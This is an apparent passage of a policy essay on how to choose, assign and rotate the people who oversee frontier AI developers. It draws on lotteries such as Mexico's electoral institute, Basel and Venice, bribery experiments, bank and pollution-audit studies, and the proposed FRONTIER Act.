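A jury could also check whether a company had kept a promise, if the promise was precise. People could argue for weeks about what Anthropic and OpenAI meant by employee-like access for evaluators. If the companies had instead promised to hand over certain test records within ten days, jurors could tell from the dates whether they had done so.

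In the United States, a federal jury with the power to overturn an agency's decisions might conflict with the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, because it would use executive power outside the president's control. A jury that published its findings and sent them to Congress would face less legal risk. States would have more freedom to experiment, for example by letting jurors review how officials choose AI auditors.

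Jurors shouldn't have to decide by themselves whether a safety evaluation is technically sound. Suppose a developer's expert testifies that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and a government expert disagrees because of how the developer ran the tests. Few jurors could tell who was right, and the rest might trust the more confident speaker. But jurors could decide whether the evaluators had run every test in the published plan, or whether a manager had deleted a finding after a call from the developer.

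Secrets are a harder problem than complexity. Jurors who handled instructions for a cyberattack or details of an unreleased model would need security vetting. The government would do the vetting and could exclude people it distrusted, regaining the control over membership that the lottery was meant to remove. American criminal courts sometimes give jurors a judge-approved summary in place of classified evidence. An oversight jury could rely on such summaries when the secret is only background to the case, but not when the dispute is about the secret itself.

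## Lotteries among qualified candidates

Citizens drawn from the whole population can't settle a technical dispute between experts, but an appointer can limit the lottery to people who understand the technology. Vetters first check applicants for competence and conflicts of interest, and a draw then fills the seats from those who pass. As with a citizens' assembly, the draw prevents anyone from choosing the members, but here the vetters control who is eligible.

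### Vetting first, then drawing

*The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (Conti and Seele, 2023) proposes filling the AI ethics boards of companies and public bodies through "qualified informed lotteries". Critics had accused the AI industry of using such boards as a façade. The proposed two-step model combines a draw with deliberation among stakeholders, as in citizens' assemblies. Conti and Seele expect it to reduce industry lobbying and give the public more of a say.

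For a 15-member board that licenses frontier models, a law could set the qualifications in advance, such as five years of relevant work and no shares in a developer. Vetters would pass or fail each applicant without ranking them, and give a written reason for every rejection. They would publish the names and declared interests of everyone who passed, so that outsiders could count how many have ties to each company. An official would then draw 15 names in public, using the software that citizens' assemblies use to select members if the board needs a balance of specialisms. Before their first decision, the new members would hear from developers, critics and people affected by the models.

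A fair lottery does little for an ethics board that its company can ignore or dissolve, because the board is only for show whoever sits on it. Lotteries are more useful for a body with legal powers.

### How the pool determines the panel

Suppose a share *p* of a large candidate pool is conflicted, and a lottery fills *n* seats. The chance that exactly *k* of the members are conflicted follows the binomial formula:

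C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. A majority on a 15-member panel is eight, so the chance of a conflicted majority is the sum of these values from *k* = 8 to *k* = 15. The table compares this chance with the chances for smaller panels.

| Conflicted share of the pool | 1 seat | 3 seats | 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
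| 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 79% |

If 30% of the pool has conflicts of interest, a 15-member panel drawn by lot has a conflicted majority about 5% of the time. A captured appointer choosing freely from the same pool could give all 15 seats to conflicted people. But once most of the pool is conflicted, a larger panel drawn by lot is more likely than a smaller one to have a conflicted majority.

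A company can therefore get a favourable panel by influencing the vetting, without rigging the draw. In a pool of 100 people, 30 of them conflicted, the chance of a conflicted majority is about 4%. If a developer gets 40 more friendly experts through the vetting, the chance rises to 50%. Vetters could produce the same increase by requiring, for example, experience of training a frontier model, if that excluded 40 of the 70 independent candidates and none of the conflicted ones. They could easily defend such a requirement as a test of competence.

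The calculation treats all conflicted members as one bloc, so it overstates the danger on questions that divide rival developers.

### Mexico's electoral institute

In 2023 Mexico's Chamber of Deputies drew lots to choose four of the 11 councillors, including the president, of the National Electoral Institute (INE), which runs the country's elections. The federal electoral tribunal (TEPJF) set out the procedure in *SUP-JE-1172/2023* (2023). After an open call, a technical committee assessed and interviewed candidates, then drew up a shortlist of five for each seat. The chamber could elect councillors by a two-thirds vote. If it had not done so by 30 March, it had to choose them by lot from the shortlists the next day.

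The argument was about the committee. MVS's *Morena justifica perfiles afines en el Comité de Evaluación* (2023) reported that the ruling party, Morena, defended a committee in which five of the seven members were ideologically close to it. El País's *El comité técnico selecciona a 20 finalistas para el INE* (2023) reported that one of the other members, Maite Azuela, voted against including six candidates, among them Guadalupe Taddei and Bertha Alcalde, the sister of the labour minister.

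López-Dóriga (2023) reported that, before the draw, Azuela saw a high chance that at least two of the four winners would be close to Morena. If two of the five names on each shortlist were close to the party, the chance would be 52%, and if three were, it would be 82%.

Six parties agreed to the draw and one opposed it, according to Radio Fórmula's *Diputados designan por insaculación a tres nuevos consejeros y presidenta del INE* (2023). For each seat, officials put five sealed envelopes into a transparent urn, and the chamber's president read out the winning name (W Radio, *Eligen a consejeros electorales por sorteo*, 2023). Taddei won the presidency of the INE. The opposition party PAN challenged her appointment and one other, but the tribunal upheld both.

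The draw stopped party leaders from choosing the individual winners. Palco Quintanarroense's *Histórica designación de la primera presidenta del INE y tres consejeros más* noted that the draw left out candidates whom critics considered close to the government, including Alcalde, but it did not keep out everyone with such ties. Ledesma (2026), in *Guadalupe Taddei, ascenso y caída*, lists a cousin of Taddei's who ran federal welfare programmes in the state of Sonora, a nephew who headed the state lithium company and a niece who was a Morena legislator. Taddei answered that her family had various political affiliations. President López Obrador defended her partly by pointing out that she had won a draw, which shows how a fair lottery can make a disputed shortlist seem more respectable.

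The lottery produced a president with relevant experience. Taddei had worked in electoral bodies since 1992 and had run Sonora's electoral institute for seven years. But the vetting may have kept better candidates off the shortlists before the draw. Azuela said in Milenio's *Entrevista / Maite Azuela* (2023) that the 92 candidates in the final stage included some with great experience and independence. She had lost the argument inside the committee, so her account is not neutral.

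Taddei resigned in October 2026 amid allegations about contracts and her ties to suppliers. Federal auditors are investigating the allegations, which she calls unproven, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico's Election Chief to Resign on 26 Oct* (2026). Even if they are true, the lottery would not be the most likely cause. A 2024 law had let her appoint the institute's senior managers, including the head of the department responsible for contracts, without the eight council votes previously required. One councillor said information about spending then became harder to get.

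Mexico draws lots only when the vote fails, so a large enough majority can avoid the draw. In August 2024 Taddei voted for a disputed allocation of seats that gave Morena and its allies two-thirds of the chamber. In April 2026 the chamber filled three council seats by 334 votes to 127, without a draw. One of the new councillors was a former adviser to President Sheinbaum with no experience in the electoral system, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico's Electoral Council Gets Three New Members* (2026).

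Taddei's replacement was still undecided in late November. Arellano (2026), in *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría*, reported that Morena and its allies had 365 deputies, enough to elect her successor alone. If the chamber misses its deadline, the Supreme Court must hold a public draw among the five best-rated candidates, according to El Imparcial's *La Suprema Corte deberá elegir a la nueva presidenta del INE* (2026). A law on AI overseers should make the draw compulsory, since a fallback lottery offers no protection against a party with enough votes to elect its own candidate.

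### Basel's professors and Venice's doge

According to *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020), powerful family dynasties and corruption seriously distorted the choice of professors at the University of Basel until the end of the 17th century. A law of 1718 introduced the "selection from three". Candidates sent proof of their qualifications to the university's governing body, which decided who was eligible. If two or three people were eligible, a lot chose between them. If more than three were eligible, a lot divided the professors into three groups, and each group nominated one candidate by secret vote. A final lot chose among the three nominees.

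The rule made it hard for a family to guarantee anyone a chair, but a dominant group kept most of its advantage. Suppose ten of 15 professors always supported their families' candidates. They would win every ordinary majority vote. If a random group of five voted instead, they would hold a majority, and so win the chair, 83% of the time. With only eight professors, they would win 57% of the time. The governing body could also reject a rival as ineligible before any lots were drawn.

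The lot sometimes turned away excellent candidates. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli lost two draws for chairs at Basel in the 1720s and left for St Petersburg. He got a Basel chair only years later. As the son of a Basel professor, he had the kind of family advantage the law was meant to reduce, but he was also one of the best scientists of his century. His case doesn't show whether Basel's professors as a group got better or worse.

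For more than five centuries, the Venetian republic used lots in choosing the people who elected its head of state, the doge, but not in choosing the doge himself. The process began with a draw of 30 members of the Great Council, and a second draw reduced them to nine. Those nine elected 40 people, who were reduced by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were reduced by lot to nine. Those nine elected 45, who were reduced by lot to 11. The 11 chose the 41 electors who voted for the doge, and the winner needed at least 25 votes.

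A family that wanted to buy the office could not know in advance whom to bribe. But the draw did not open the office to ordinary Venetians, because nearly everyone on the Great Council was noble. The final vote let the electors compare the candidates' abilities, which a lottery for the office itself would have ruled out. Berger and colleagues cite research contrasting Venice's long stability with the civil wars of Genoa, which adopted a similar method much later. This contrast is indirect evidence about the quality of government, and the two cities differed in many other ways.

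The Venetian method would suit the choice of a director for an AI testing centre. If 30% of the qualified candidates have conflicts of interest, drawing the director by lot selects a conflicted candidate 30% of the time. A selection committee of 15 people drawn from the same pool has a conflicted majority only 5% of the time, and it can still choose the best candidate. The committee should vote soon after the draw, before companies can approach its members.

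### Whether luck makes leaders behave better

Someone who wins a tough competition may start to feel entitled to the rewards of office. Berger and colleagues thought overconfident leaders would show more restraint if they knew luck had played a part in their selection, and tested this with 864 students in Zurich.

They divided the students into 144 groups of six and chose each group's leader in one of three ways. In 48 groups, the leader was the person who answered the most general-knowledge questions correctly. In another 48, a lottery chose among all six members. In the remaining 48, a lottery chose among the three highest scorers, as in Basel. Leaders counted as overconfident if they thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had.

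Each leader then decided how to divide real money. The fairest option gave everyone 210 units, and the default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. Two selfish options gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, or the leader 370 and the others 10 each. The selfish options also reduced the total, from 1,260 units under the fairest option to 420 under the most selfish. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option. Its last two columns follow from the study's regression results.

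| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Overconfident leaders were much less selfish when a lottery had chosen them from the top three. The other leaders were more selfish when chosen this way, and overall the selection method made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted only the effect on overconfident leaders, and they left the behaviour of underconfident leaders to future research.

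The mixed method selected less competent leaders. Leaders chosen by competition answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, but those drawn by lot from the top three answered only about 3.5 more. Berger and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which a well-designed mixed method always beats pure competition. This result depends on the assumption that the lottery prevents enough abuse of power to make up for the lost competence. In the experiment, selfish choices fell only from 15 to 13, which only weakly supports that assumption.

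The students led their groups for a few minutes, and nobody tried to bribe them or offer them a job. The experiment therefore can't show whether a lottery protects overseers from AI companies. The better reason to use a lottery is that it limits what an appointer can do.

### What a lottery costs in competence

A lottery makes no use of what the vetters learned about which candidate is best. The average loss in quality is the difference between the best candidate's score and the average score of everyone in the draw. If three finalists deserve scores of 90, 88 and 86, the loss is two points on average, but if they deserve 90, 70 and 65, it is 15. Vetters can reduce the loss by raising the pass mark, but this shrinks the pool and makes each of their decisions more important.

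Unreliable scores exaggerate the differences in ability between candidates, so a lottery sacrifices less ability than it appears to. Suppose only 40% of the variation in interview scores reflects differences in ability and the rest is error. A candidate who scores ten points above the applicants' average is then, on average, only four points better in ability. Scores for AI overseers are probably quite unreliable, because the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and few people have a long record in the job.

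Whether a lottery is the better choice also depends on how far the public can trust the appointer. Suppose an honest appointer would choose someone two points better than the average draw, while a captured one would choose someone 20 points worse. A lottery then gives a better result on average if the chance of a captured appointer is above one in 11, or about 9%. These figures are invented, but a 9% risk seems plausible for a board that can block a profitable model.

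A lottery is a poor choice when one candidate has a rare and necessary skill. If only one person in a pool of 100 has tested whether models can help build biological weapons, a draw for 15 seats has an 85% chance of leaving that person out. The board could hold a separate draw for each specialism, but small pools are easy to stack. If three of the four qualified biologists used to work for the same developer, a draw for one seat has a 75% chance of choosing one of them. For such a seat, appointing someone and publishing the reasons is probably safer.

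Missing any one expert matters less on a large advisory body such as the EU's Scientific Panel, which has sixty seats. The Commission already keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants. It could start by drawing replacements from that list by lot within each specialism, and compare their work with that of the members it picked itself.

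## Assigning and rotating overseers

Once an oversight body has filled its seats, someone must decide which overseer examines which developer, and for how long. A developer that can pick its own examiner, or keep the same one for ten years, has less need to influence appointments to the body. Rotation is the planned replacement of overseers, either by assigning them to a different developer or by ending their time in office. It makes a corrupt relationship harder to build, but it also wastes some of what the overseer has learned about the developer.

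### Why rotation can break a corrupt deal

Suppose a developer secretly pays an overseer a bribe *b* before each review and expects leniency in return. An overseer who is lenient loses *c*, which covers the work of hiding problems and the risk of punishment. No court will enforce this deal, so the overseer could take the bribe and still be strict. The developer could then only stop paying. After each review, the same overseer reviews the developer again with probability *q*. Otherwise the overseer moves to a different company and the deal ends.

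A strict overseer keeps the current bribe but gets no more. A lenient one pays *c* now and earns a profit of *b* − *c* at every later review. The chance of reaching the next review is *q*, the chance of reaching the one after that is *q*², and so on, so the expected future profit is:

(*b* − *c*) × (*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …) = (*b* − *c*) × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

Leniency pays only if this profit is at least *c*, which simplifies to:

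*q* ≥ *c* ÷ *b*

If the bribe is 10 and leniency costs the overseer 6, the threshold is a 60% chance of staying. An overseer with a 90% chance of staying expects a future profit of 36, which is more than the 6 that leniency costs now. At a 50% chance, the expected future profit falls to 4, which is less than 6, so the overseer does better to keep the bribe and be strict. A developer that foresees this has no reason to pay.

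### How a developer can get round rotation

The developer can offer more money. The smallest bribe that works is *c* ÷ *q*. If *c* is 6, that bribe is about 7 when the overseer has a 90% chance of staying, 12 at 50%, and 60 at 10%. Rotation therefore raises the price of leniency, but it stops the deal only if that price exceeds what leniency is worth to the developer. Launching a frontier model a few months earlier could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Rotation would still help, because investigators can find a large payment more easily than a small one, but it can't replace criminal law and financial checks.

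The model also assumes that overseers never return to a developer they have left. If a body reassigns its evaluators at random among a few developers, they will return often. An evaluator who expects to do nine more reviews, split evenly among three developers, will meet the bribing developer about three more times. If the evaluator gains 4 each time, those meetings are worth 12, twice what the evaluator loses by being lenient now. With ten developers, the evaluator would expect 0.9 meetings, worth 3.6, and the deal would fail. The break-even point is six developers, and only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. A rule against returning to the same developer for several years would solve this problem.

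A later job is harder to guard against, because any company in the industry can offer one. If a reputation for leniency raises an overseer's chance of such a job by ten percentage points, and the job is worth 100 on the same scale, the expected reward is 10. That exceeds the cost of 6 whichever company the overseer reviews next, so *q* no longer matters and rotation between companies does little. Rotating overseers out of office, as a single non-renewable term does, may make such a job more tempting.

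How serious this is depends on what developers want from new hires. A company gains nothing when an overseer goes easy on its rival, and it may prefer to hire someone known for finding faults.

Informational capture can also persist despite rotation. Moving an evaluator from one laboratory to another may weaken personal loyalties, but not assumptions that all the laboratories share.

### Bribery experiments

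In 1998 the German federal government ordered its agencies to rotate staff in posts prone to corruption. Nobody had yet tested whether rotation reduced bribery. Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested it with students at the University of Bonn, who played firms and public officials under instructions that never mentioned bribery.

Abbink's 1999 working paper, *Staff Rotation*, describes the game. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official between one and nine talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of two talers. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered. Accepting also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.

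The official then made either an honest or a corrupt decision. The honest one gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The corrupt one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three from each of the other 16 people in the session. A bribe of six talers was worth 18 to the official, and returning the favour with a corrupt decision cost the official six.

In one version the same firm and official played together throughout. In the other, the organisers re-matched them at random every round.

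| | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra bribe after a corrupt decision, compared with an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |
| Average payoff per player per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Rotation cut the average bribe by 44% and corrupt decisions by 67%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. Without rotation, many pairs of firms and officials built up enough trust to make bribery work, and rotation destroyed most of that trust. Purely selfish players would not have bribed even without rotation. Everyone knew the game had 30 rounds, so a selfish official would never return a favour in the last one, and a firm that reasoned backwards from there would never start paying. With rotation, officials still made a corrupt decision in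 one round out of seven.

This experiment favoured rotation in one important way, because the players were anonymous and could not recognise anyone they had met before. Each firm met only three different officials, so the same pairs met repeatedly, but the organisers hid this from them. Evaluators and developers in frontier AI would know each other's names and could resume an old arrangement. The figures for fixed pairs also came from earlier sessions, though with the same software and nearly identical instructions. The students risked about 35 marks each rather than a career or a prison sentence.

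Later experiments separated the effect on officials from the effect on the firms bribing them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren 2020) compared strangers with regular partners in both countries. Chinese and German officials were both less likely to return a favour to a stranger and more likely to keep the bribe without doing anything in return. German firms seem to have expected this, because they bribed strangers less often and offered them less. The drop among Chinese firms was not statistically significant.

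*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning any bribe. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered one, but officials accepted fewer, and corrupt decisions became rarer. The model above can't explain this result, because its overseer breaks the deal by taking the money and being strict anyway. Rotation apparently also makes some officials reluctant to enter a deal. The researchers explain why firms offered bribes that officials refused with a theory in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

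Rotation changed what officials did in all these experiments, but only the German firms clearly offered less. An AI oversight body that rotates its staff should therefore expect some offers to continue. It should require staff to report every approach, and it shouldn't take continued reports as proof that rotation has failed.

### Banks that alternate between two supervisors

The best field evidence comes from American banking, where a 1994 law made state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year, not to prevent corruption. Because the supervisors alternate on a set schedule, regardless of the bank's condition, researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank.

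In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the safety ratings that federal and state supervisors gave banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both applied identical rules. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the score for management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement.

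Banks held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal supervisors than under state ones. Some began to adjust their accounts as a federal examination approached. In states whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with the federal ones, more banks failed, and more were unable to repay the aid they had received in the financial crisis.

Agarwal and colleagues examined why state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. The gap was larger where local unemployment was high, which suggests that state supervisors worried about harming the local economy. It was also larger where they lacked money and trained staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the revolving door. This is reassuring, but if the hope of a bank job made state and federal supervisors equally lenient, comparing them would not reveal it.

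Bank supervision became significantly more lenient after 1994, when the two supervisors began to alternate instead of both examining the banks in every period. A strict overseer has less influence when it examines only every other time, particularly if a more lenient one reverses its results in between. This is relevant to AI because national governments also worry about economic growth. If the American testing centre and the UK AI Security Institute took turns testing new models, a developer could hold back its most doubtful release until the more lenient body's turn.

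Alternation did reveal a bias that nobody could have measured if each bank had kept one supervisor. Measuring such a bias would be much harder in AI because there are so few developers. Reviewing five developers every six months would produce 30 results in three years, or 15 for each of two evaluators. If one evaluator found serious faults in six reviews and the other in three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Two equally strict evaluators would split nine such reviews at least that unevenly about 43% of the time. The two could learn more by sometimes testing the same model separately and comparing their reports.

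### Who picks the auditor

Rotation limits how long a relationship lasts, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has influence from the first day. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution audits, because large industrial plants had to hire the private auditors who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit.

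For about half of the plants, the researchers changed three things at once. The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. In response, plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when a plant had not chosen them. The false reports were therefore due more to how plants hired auditors than to a shortage of honest auditors.

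Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. It would probably have achieved less, since an auditor whose work nobody checks can save money by inventing readings, no matter who pays the fee. Rotation alone would have a similar weakness. An auditor who must leave a plant after three years still wants managers at other plants to hear that he is easy to work with, and an AI overseer may similarly want a good reputation among all developers.

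The comparison with AI is also limited because an engineer can measure the same pollutant from a chimney again, but auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a developer manages catastrophic risk well enough. Rechecks would work best for the parts of a review that another team can repeat, such as dangerous-capability tests on a stored copy of the model. The more a verdict depends on judgement, the less a recheck can prove that the first auditor was dishonest.

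### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let AI companies choose their own auditors. Each year, every "large frontier developer" would have to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

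Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also "retain an independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. It must report at least every six months. The provisions on audits and verification do not require rotation or random assignment, and they do not limit how long an organisation may serve one developer.

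They do contain other safeguards. Neither party to the yearly audit may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the results. To get a licence, a verification organisation must prove its independence from the AI industry. It must also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a draft softened. The Under Secretary would write detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether the organisations were really independent.

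The strongest safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if a model the organisation verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the organisation had spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer ignore it. This gives an organisation a good reason to be strict, but the less likely a failure is to be discovered, the weaker that reason becomes. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient organisation could collect fees for years before being exposed. The bill also protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the licence is the main thing they could lose.

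Letting developers choose their overseers works against these safeguards. If a government licenses four organisations and one is noticeably more lenient than the rest, all five of the country's developers could hire that one. Random assignment would give it only 1.25 developers on average. The other three would also have less reason to lower their standards, because leniency would no longer win them clients.

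The bill has something like Gujarat's rechecks. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the government may require the developer to obtain this assessment, and the bill doesn't say that a different organisation must carry it out. It also doesn't require any random checks, so an Under Secretary who wanted to favour the industry could choose not to order any.

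Congress could bring the bill closer to the Gujarat system with fairly small changes. The Under Secretary could choose each developer's verification organisation by public lottery from those with a licence, the right skills and no ties to the developer. Developers would pay into a fund, as the bill already has them do with registration fees, and the fund would pay the organisations. A different organisation would repeat part of a few randomly chosen reviews each year. Without such changes, the Under Secretary might be able to limit organisations' years of service through the conflict-of-interest rules. Taking the choice away from developers by regulation would be harder, because the bill requires developers to retain an organisation themselves.

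A public draw would also protect developers. If officials could assign auditors as they liked, they might send the harshest one to a company that had fallen out with the president. For the same reason, the European Commission could draw lots among the members of its Scientific Panel who have the right expertise and no ties to the company to decide who leads each task.

The bill would leave states little room to try random assignment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party auditing. The summary lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets.

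The bill is not close to becoming law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). He drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September to amend it and add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But St. George (2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

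OpenAI supports a requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may want scrutiny, but any company also has less to fear from an auditor it can choose.

A rival draft from Anthropic would give developers still more freedom. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the draft, but the part it named concerns state laws, not evaluators.

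### What rotation costs in expertise

Abbink's experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as training costs, higher salaries for staff who can do several jobs, and mistakes by people who are new to a case. Financial auditing provides the most evidence on these drawbacks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads the audit of a listed American company to step aside after five years, although the audit firm can stay.

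Some studies suggest that long relationships with clients make auditors more lenient. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) examined Australian companies before rotation was compulsory there. Audit partners who had served a financially troubled company for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might not survive. But the study found no sign that long service worsened a common measure of accounting quality.

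*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusually direct data from China on the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. The new partner looked at the accounts afresh, and the departing partner apparently took more care because a successor would soon see the files. The small model of bribery leaves out this benefit of rotation, which exists even when nobody is corrupt.

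American studies are less favourable to rotation. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found lower reporting quality in the first two years with a new partner than in the last two with the old one. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential data from the audit regulator and found no evidence that quality declined over a partner's term. It also found little benefit from a fresh look afterwards, although new partners' teams worked more hours. Audit firms seem to prevent most of the disruption by preparing for the change, which costs money but keeps the loss of knowledge small.

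Changing the whole firm is more disruptive. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. For AI, it would be cheaper to keep a verification organisation and change the person in charge. The FRONTIER Act already requires a lead partner to sign each assessment, so Congress could easily add a limit on how many years that partner can work with one developer. But a new partner at the same firm still wants to keep the client, so changing partners would not help much unless someone independent of the developer pays the firm.

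### Seven years for weapons and nuclear inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and weapons sites, normally limits its staff to seven years of service in total. This keeps posts open to new people from its member states and prevents a permanent inspectorate from becoming complacent. But it also forces out people with rare expertise in recognising and handling chemical weapons, so member states have had to allow exceptions to keep or rehire some experienced inspectors.

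The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they work beside the operators every day. They too have a seven-year limit, but it applies only to their time at any one plant. After that, an inspector can move to another plant or to a different job at the commission. The commission loses the inspector's knowledge of one site's equipment and staff but keeps their general knowledge of reactors. No experiment has tested whether seven years is the right length for either body, or whether the limits have prevented any capture.

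The nuclear arrangement is the better model for AI. When an evaluator leaves the oversight body altogether, the body loses all of that person's expertise, quite possibly to a developer. If the evaluator moves to another developer instead, the body loses only the use of what they know about the previous company's tools and staff. With five developers and two years at each, an evaluator would return to the first ten years after starting there, so the body could also avoid repeat assignments without hiring more evaluators.

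Seven years would be too long for an evaluator to stay at one developer. Nuclear reactors change little in that time, but a frontier developer replaces its models within months, so long experience of its older systems soon loses value while personal ties to its staff keep growing. Very short tours are also wasteful. If an evaluator takes six months to learn a company's systems, half the evaluators on one-year tours are still learning at any moment, compared with a quarter on two-year tours and a tenth on five-year tours.

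Two or three years therefore seems a reasonable starting point for the terms of evaluators who work inside a laboratory, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. These evaluators are the closest thing in AI to resident inspectors, and probably the overseers most likely to befriend the people they watch. Each developer could have at least two, with start dates a year apart, like staggered terms on a board, so that a newcomer always has an experienced colleague. The newcomer should also repeat some of the predecessor's tests, since the Chinese audit results suggest that people work more carefully when they know a successor will check their work.

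Rotating evaluators between AI developers risks exposing trade secrets, a smaller problem at nuclear plants, which rarely compete on secret technology. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would know OpenAI's methods and perhaps its unreleased models. With two evaluators per developer on two-year tours, ten people would learn each company's secrets over ten years, compared with two if there were no rotation. Developers will reasonably use this as an argument against rotation. The body could reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to work on the developer's premises and take no files with them, and by leaving a few months between postings so that some of the secrets go out of date.

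## Jobs before and after office

Rotation can separate an overseer from one developer, but the overseer may still hope for a job elsewhere in the industry. Hiring overseers from AI companies can bring in scarce knowledge, and the prospect of a good job later may persuade talented people to accept a government salary for a few years. However, overseers may do favours for a past or future employer.

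### How a hoped-for job might change an overseer's work

Economists' "quid pro quo" theory predicts that overseers will be lenient towards the companies most likely to hire them, even if the two sides never discuss a deal. For example, an evaluator at a government institute who wants to join a frontier developer could overlook weaknesses in its models, hoping to be rewarded with a job.

An overseer who hopes to work for a developer after her term might do better by being strict. A developer can't easily tell how good she is at her job, and finding a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed would prove it. On this theory, the toughest overseers get the best offers because toughness is a sign of skill.

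A less obvious strategy is to make the rules complicated. If only a few insiders understand a 400-page testing standard, companies will pay well for their help. An overseer with this motive would look strict, but much of the work she demanded would not make AI any safer.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, argue that the result depends on what companies want from their recruits. If they want expertise, overseers have a reason to enforce the rules vigorously. If they want someone who can influence former colleagues, overseers have a reason to go easy on them.

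### Patent examiners and their future employers

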